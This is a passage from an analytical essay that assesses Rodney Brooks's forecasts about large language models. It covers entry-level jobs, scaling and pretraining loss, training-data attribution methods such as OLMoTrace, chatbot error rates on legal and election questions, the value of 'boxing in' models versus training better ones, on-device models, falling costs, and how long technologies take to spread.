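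AI may not be the main cause. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. The decline also began when ChatGPT was brand new and could not have replaced many programmers. Yale's Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations across the American economy was not changing much faster than it had during earlier waves of technology. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment of software developers and testers would grow by 15% between 2024 and 2034.

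Brooks's claim about coding looks right so far, but it leaves out that a profession can survive while becoming much harder to enter, which matters to young people looking for a first job. The payroll figures end in mid-2025, before the far stronger coding agents of 2026, so they can't show whether the decline has since spread to older developers.

Scientists seem to be getting busier. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. If ideas become quick to produce and experiments stay slow, laboratories will want more people to run experiments, at least for a while. The study's sponsors included Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech,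 which are not equally neutral, since Google sells AI tools.

Young mathematicians are much gloomier. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all replied before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October, and so before the Riemann proof.

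The survey measures fear rather than lost positions, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. OpenAI argues that human expertise "becomes more valuable, not less", because people choose the problems and interpret the results. That may be true of established professors, but it is less convincing for students, who have traditionally built careers by solving the sort of problem that a model can now solve from one prompt. However, universities decide how many mathematicians to employ, and they change slowly.

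### More training

Brooks also doubted that developers could fix LLMs by feeding them more data and computing power. Performance had improved greatly when developers moved from fairly small networks to fairly large ones, and he thought they had assumed that still larger networks would bring similar gains. He wrote that this was "probably not the case" and cited a *Wall Street Journal* story about disappointing progress.

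Many insiders shared this doubt. In December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told a large AI conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet to learn from. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model yet, in February 2025, many users found it a modest improvement for a very high price.

Developers had already found another way to use computing power to make LLMs more capable. A reasoning model is an LLM that writes out its working at length before it answers. Training on problems with checkable answers makes it more likely to produce working that leads to a correct answer. OpenAI released the first of these models, o1, in September 2024. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI found that accuracy kept rising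 both with more of this training and with more time to work on each problem.

Brooks knew of the change, since he mentioned the arrival of "inference mechanisms" in the same post, but he didn't take it into account when he dismissed the case for more learning. His doubt held up fairly well through 2025 if he meant only pretraining, but it was wrong within months if he meant all training.

In January 2026 Brooks repeated the doubt in a weaker form: "More training doesn't make things better necessarily." Few people would dispute this, because "necessarily" allows for almost any outcome. But later data on pretraining went strongly against his underlying doubt that more training helps.

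Developers measure pretraining by its loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of T tokens, the loss is −(1/T) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), so it falls as the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that come next. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the loss roughly follows the formula L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ, where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain at any scale. With their estimate of 0.34 for α, making a model ten times as large cuts A/Nᵅ by a little more than half. The next tenfold increase cuts the remainder of that term by the same proportion, so steady growth in scale should bring smaller and smaller gains.

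OpenAI published its own record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

The figures come from one company and measure how well its models predict its own code, so other kinds of text may have improved less. They are also partly consistent with Brooks's doubt, because he had questioned only whether more data and power would be enough. If extra scale alone should have brought diminishing gains, better training methods probably explain much of the acceleration. But he presented the doubt as a reason to expect disappointment from LLMs, and anyone who relied on it would have been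 surprised by almost everything that happened with them in 2026.

### General intelligence, and the forecasts on the other side

The results of 2026 also bear on two claims Brooks made in January 2023: that LLMs "are not the foundation for generally intelligent systems" and that no "super powerful AI" was around the corner. He defined neither term. An LLM can be the foundation of a system that also uses tools, memory or proof checkers, so results from such a system can still count against the first claim.

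Epoch's trial showed that no system in December 2026 can do everything a capable person can. But the most general systems built so far are LLMs with further training and software around them, and the same kind of model can write programs, diagnose patients and settle open problems in geometry. The claim about foundations now looks more likely wrong than right, though it could still prove correct if progress stalls short of human judgment and some other approach succeeds.

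His remark about super powerful AI was correct for 2023 and 2024, the longest period "around the corner" can reasonably cover, but it would have been a poor prediction for 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that on the day of the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and that it was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September.

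The people Brooks was arguing against made mistakes too, and their predictions about AI at work in 2025 were clearly worse than his. In the first week of January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, promised a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, concluded that none of this had happened. Coding agents worked, but other professions got nothing comparable, and ChatGPT Agent tried for 14 minutes to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website and failed.

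Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was a better guide than Brooks in January 2025 to what models could do by the end of 2026. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he wrote that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and to carry out tasks lasting days or weeks as a smart employee would. Models have since proved unsolved theorems, but Epoch's trial suggests that they still fall short as employees.

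Brooks's forecast about jobs has been more accurate so far than Amodei's. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The two forecasts can't both be right, and Amodei's period ends in May 2030, a few months after a fair deadline for Brooks's list.

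## January 2026: a ten-year prediction about explaining and constraining language models

Brooks's newest prediction about LLMs has an end date, unlike his earlier ones. He first posted it on social media on 26 March 2025, along with predictions about quantum computers, self-driving cars, humanoid robots and neural computation. He added all five to the January 2026 scorecard, where they cover 2026 to 2035.

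Brooks predicted that LLMs "that can explain which data led to what outputs" would be "key to non annoying/dangerous/stupid deployments", and that developers would surround LLMs with mechanisms to keep them "boxed in". He wrote that these mechanisms, which most applications still lacked, would be "where the arms races occur".

Brooks gave no measure of success for either claim. The claim about explanation should count as right if, by the end of 2035, hospitals, law firms and other careful buyers generally refuse LLMs that can't show where their output came from. It should count as wrong if such buyers use LLMs that can't do this for a lot of serious work. The claim about boxing in LLMs should count as right if companies win customers mainly through better controls, and wrong if they win them mainly through better models. The existence of some controls in 2035 would not be enough, because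 every large chatbot already had them in 2025.

### Training data and web pages

"Which data" is ambiguous, but it most naturally refers to training data, the text a model learned from. The sign of progress Brooks cited in January 2026, however, was that Google's Gemini "now gives real citations with links". Those links lead to web pages that Gemini finds while answering, which are much easier to provide than the training data behind an answer.

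A chatbot that cites the web first runs a search. Software copies passages from the results into the token buffer, which the model uses to generate its reply. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a reader open a link and check the claim. The technique reveals nothing about the model's training, and the model can still misread a page or attach a link to a statement the page doesn't support.

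*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) described a system that traces a model's reply to training data after the model has written it. The system works with the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data. It searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, for passages that match the reply word for word.

It first finds every run of tokens in the reply that also appears in the training data. A run can't continue past the end of a sentence or start partway through a word, and the system discards any run that sits inside a longer one. Checking every run against every document would take far too long, so the developers sorted all the positions in the training text in advance by the text that starts at each one. Finding a run is then like looking up a word in a dictionary. For a reply of L tokens and training data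 of N tokens, the work grows in proportion to L log N.

Many of the matches are common phrases of no interest. To filter them out, the system scores each run by multiplying the overall frequencies of its tokens in the training data, so long runs with rare words get the lowest scores. It keeps the lowest-scoring runs, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply. It then fetches up to ten documents for each run, merges overlaps, and ranks the documents with a standard search-engine formula that gives more weight to distinctive words shared with the question and the reply. Processing a typical reply takes about four and a half seconds.

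A match doesn't show that the document caused the model to write those words. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes, or even as citations that support the reply. Small changes in wording also defeat the method. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did poorly at identifying the source of code passages longer than 15 tokens after variables were renamed.

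To show that a training document caused an output, researchers would have to know what the model would have written without that document in its training data. Nobody can retrain a large model billions of times to test each document. A classic shortcut, the influence function, estimates the effect from gᵀH⁻¹g′, where g and g′ describe how small changes to the weights would affect the model's performance on the output and on the document, and H is a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries.

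Researchers therefore approximate, and the approximations need less and less computing power. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several methods on models with 110 billion weights, using only four processors. But according to *DebugLM* (2026), the results become unstable for models that go through several stages of training, as the leading chatbots do. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) still called finding the most influential training data "a fundamental open problem".

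The start-up Guide Labs has come closest to the product Brooks described. Its February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes a model that can trace any token it writes to its training data. The company's technical paper from August, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), makes the weaker claim that the software retrieves the training passages most similar to the output, and calls this "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". In June, Plant and Guo's *Introducing Clarity* (2026) offered a chatbot with this feature as an invitation-only research preview.

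None of the leading commercial chatbots appears to have anything comparable. Their developers mostly keep their training data secret, and those facing lawsuits over copied text have little reason to show users where it came from. Web citations, however, are common. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot all provide them, and Google said in July 2025 that its AI Overviews, the summaries with links above its search results, had more than two billion monthly users.

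If Brooks meant training data, there has been almost no progress toward what he predicted in the first year, and LLMs have spread anyway. If he meant any kind of source, the prediction was partly true before he made it, since Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already citing web pages in early 2023. The version about training data is more interesting but probably wrong. For example, a lawyer who wants to know whether a precedent exists needs to see the judgment itself, and has little need to know which training text the model learned from.

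### False output

Brooks was right that people need a way to check what LLMs tell them. He pointed to lawyers and judges who had relied on invented precedents. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such inventions. It had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025, and that autumn Charlotin was finding two or three new cases a day, up from about two a week before the spring. The database includes only inventions that somebody caught. Its growth also reflects more lawyers using chatbots and more judges checking, so it doesn't show that the models got worse.

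Retrieving real sources reduces errors, but not enough to make the answers reliable. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested commercial legal research tools that look up cases before answering. The tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers between 17% and 33% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4 on its own. Gemini was also a poor example to choose. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists assessed about 3,000 chatbot answers about the news. They found significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers, the highest rate among the four assistants, largely because of poor sourcing.

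Newer models still get some simple questions wrong, even when a mistake could have serious consequences. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the American midterm elections. In October 2026, 14% of their answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Copilot and one in three for Claude. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, got a similar overall result in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026). The institute judged that 12% of answers to its general questions in English could mislead voters, and Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

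In other tests, chatbots did better or worse depending on the task. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) described a study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be ecstatic if students did as well with a search engine. That comparison is fair for propaganda, but a voter can get the date of an election from an official website with almost no risk of error.

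Anthropic responded to the voting test by saying that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. This would have been strong evidence for Brooks, since it implies that the safeguards prevent many errors, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on Claude's website.

### Better models or better boxes

In January 2026, Brooks wrote that more training doesn't necessarily help, but "Boxing things in does." His best example was coding assistants. When he first used ChatGPT, he wanted to adapt a compiler to Apple's M1 chips, and it recommended library calls with names that looked just like Apple's. When he tried to build the program, he discovered that the calls didn't exist. A modern coding assistant can try to build the program itself, read the error message and correct the mistake. Developers can also limit which files it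 may change and require a person to approve risky steps.

Programming is a good field for separating the two effects, because researchers can run different models in the same software, or the same model in different software. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo real bugs to fix in open-source programs. It fixed 11% of them with an ordinary command line and 18% with commands designed for an LLM. The change in software raised the success rate by more than half without further training.

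Since then, better models have contributed much more. The same research group tests models using a simple program of about 100 lines, which gives them only a command line. With this program, GPT-4o fixed about 22% of the test's faults, and Claude Opus 4.5, released a year after that version of GPT-4o, fixed about 74%. Anthropic's 80.9% for Opus 4.5 came from a more elaborate set-up. On this rough comparison, better models account for about 50 percentage points of the gain and better software for about seven. The test measures only whether an assistant fixes the fault, not whether it deletes something important along the way, and controls probably matter more for preventing such deletions.

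Brooks also distinguished too sharply between training and boxing in. Developers use the same tests to catch bad programs when a customer uses an assistant and to reward good programs during training. He called coding assistants "specialized LLMs", and further training is one of the main ways to specialize an LLM.

The best evidence for Brooks's claim about boxing in is Anthropic's decision to pause the release of new frontier models to the general public. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced at the end of November that the pause would last until the company's misuse filters, which screen what people ask a model and what it replies, improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with development. Brooks had written that companies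 able to control their LLMs "will be able to deliver useable product", and Anthropic, a leading developer, was holding back products because its controls weren't good enough.

Still, Brooks was mainly worried about LLMs that make things up, while Anthropic's filters are meant for models capable enough to give dangerous help. The models became that capable mostly through training. Amodei also doesn't rely on filters alone. He writes that keeping control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it and how well they can see what is happening inside it.

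Brooks expected new companies to specialize in controlling LLMs, and he had seen advertisements for one on San Francisco's buses. A market for such companies exists. In 2025 the security companies Palo Alto Networks, Check Point and F5 each agreed to buy a young firm that protects AI systems. This part of the prediction has a good chance of coming true, although model developers may do most of this work themselves.

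### Phones, costs and new kinds of neural network

Brooks also predicted that by 2036 academics would develop several promising alternatives to the artificial neurons inside an LLM, but that no clear winner would emerge. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function: y = f(a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ). Brooks dates this design to 1960 and considers it extremely primitive compared with what neuroscientists have since learned about real neurons.

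This prediction is likely to come true because alternatives already exist. Examples include spiking networks, whose units exchange brief pulses as nerve cells do, and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. The prediction is most likely to fail if one approach becomes dominant early, which is more likely now that AI can do some of the research.

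Brooks thought there was an "incredible financial incentive" to replace today's networks, partly because of their size. He wrote that LLMs have hundreds of billions of weights and take up more than a terabyte, so they "can not be used on phones". This size is right for the largest models, since 500 billion weights at two bytes each fill a terabyte. But Apple's model for recent iPhones has only about 3 billion weights, compressed to about two bits each, so they fit in roughly three-quarters of a gigabyte. Google had put a small LLM, Gemini Nano, on a phone in December 2023, two years before Brooks made the claim. These models can summarize messages and suggest replies, but they are far weaker than the best LLMs, which run in data centres and don't fit on phones.

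His other reason was the cost of training a new model, which he put in the billions of dollars. Using LLMs, however, has quickly become much cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

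These figures don't refute Brooks, because the cost of reaching a fixed standard can fall while developers spend more on training better models. A company that spends a billion dollars on training would still pay a lot for a design that halved the bill. But new kinds of network have to compete with old ones that keep improving. If the 13-fold rate lasted five years, which is unlikely, a given result would become about 370,000 times cheaper without any new kind of neuron. The fall in costs therefore makes it more likely that no winner will emerge by 2036, but it weakens Brooks's argument that cost will drive people to look for one.

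### Peak hype and payback

Brooks also said in January 2026 that "we are peak popular hype" in AI and robotics, and called this the craziest of the many hype cycles he had seen. Two years earlier, he thought LLMs might already be past their peak. The new date was probably too early as well, since technology shares set a record in October 2026.

He added that the hype did not mean the next decade's results would "pay back the massive investments" in AI and robotics. This claims only that payback isn't guaranteed, which hardly anyone would dispute. A more useful version would predict that, by 2036, AI companies and the owners of their data centres will have earned less than investors put in. That could easily happen even if LLMs prove very useful. The chips in data centres go out of date within several years, so they have to earn back their cost quickly, and competition may force companies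 to pass most of the savings from cheaper AI on to customers. Railways transformed the 19th-century economy but still ruined many of their investors. However, demand for AI could grow faster than prices fall, particularly if models keep improving as they did in 2026.

### How long technologies take to spread

Brooks makes his general case for patience in the August 2026 essay that gave software 20 years or more to spread and economies more than 50 to change. He thinks a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, while hype can spread in months. He also thinks hardware takes even longer than software to reach large scale. In his view, people make terrible forecasts because they confuse these time scales, for example when they see rapid progress in a laboratory and expect businesses to change just as fast.

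His main software example, the rise of Unix and Linux, is weaker than it looks. He used Microsoft's adoption of Linux in 2012 as a milestone, but Microsoft sold the main rival system, so it had good reason to adopt Linux late. It had already sold its own version of Unix, Xenix, for much of the 1980s. IBM committed a billion dollars to Linux for 2001, only ten years after Linux appeared. Android, a phone operating system built on Linux, came out in 2008 and had a billion users by 2014.

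The World Wide Web, which he left out, partly fits his argument. It opened to the public in 1991, and about half of American adults were online by 2000. But online sales were about 1% of American retail sales that year and still only about 16% in 2024. People started using the web quickly, but shops and warehouses took decades to reorganize around it. The same could well happen with LLMs.

His 50-year rule for whole economies has a similarly mixed record. Electricity roughly supports it. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors provided less than 5% of the power for American factory machinery around 1900, and that the big productivity gains came only in the 1920s. Shipping containers, another of Brooks's examples, took less time. The first modern container ship sailed in 1956, and most trading countries had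 container ports by the early 1980s. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2016) found that containers had raised trade between rich countries several-fold within about 20 years of their adoption.

Brooks had made a similar argument in *Deployment at scale takes decades* in April 2025, using an example from his own research. He recalled that in 1985 he and a group in Toulouse independently worked out how a robot could correct its map after recognizing a place it had already visited. The idea took about 30 years to start becoming practical, and it could not be used at large scale until processors were cheap. He advised readers to laugh at anyone who promises to change the world in two years with a barely working laboratory demonstration. This is good advice, but it no longer applies to LLMs, which have had working products and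 enormous numbers of users for several years.

A reader of the August essay asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, especially with generative AI. An unsigned reply, evidently from Brooks, accused the reader of making the "this time is different" mistake and ended, "You are wrong." The reader's suggestion has more support than the reply allowed. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, which fits Brooks's view, but also that newer technologies spread faster than older ones. Twenty years is a sensible first guess for how long businesses will take to reorganize around LLMs, but there is no good historical reason to treat it as a minimum.
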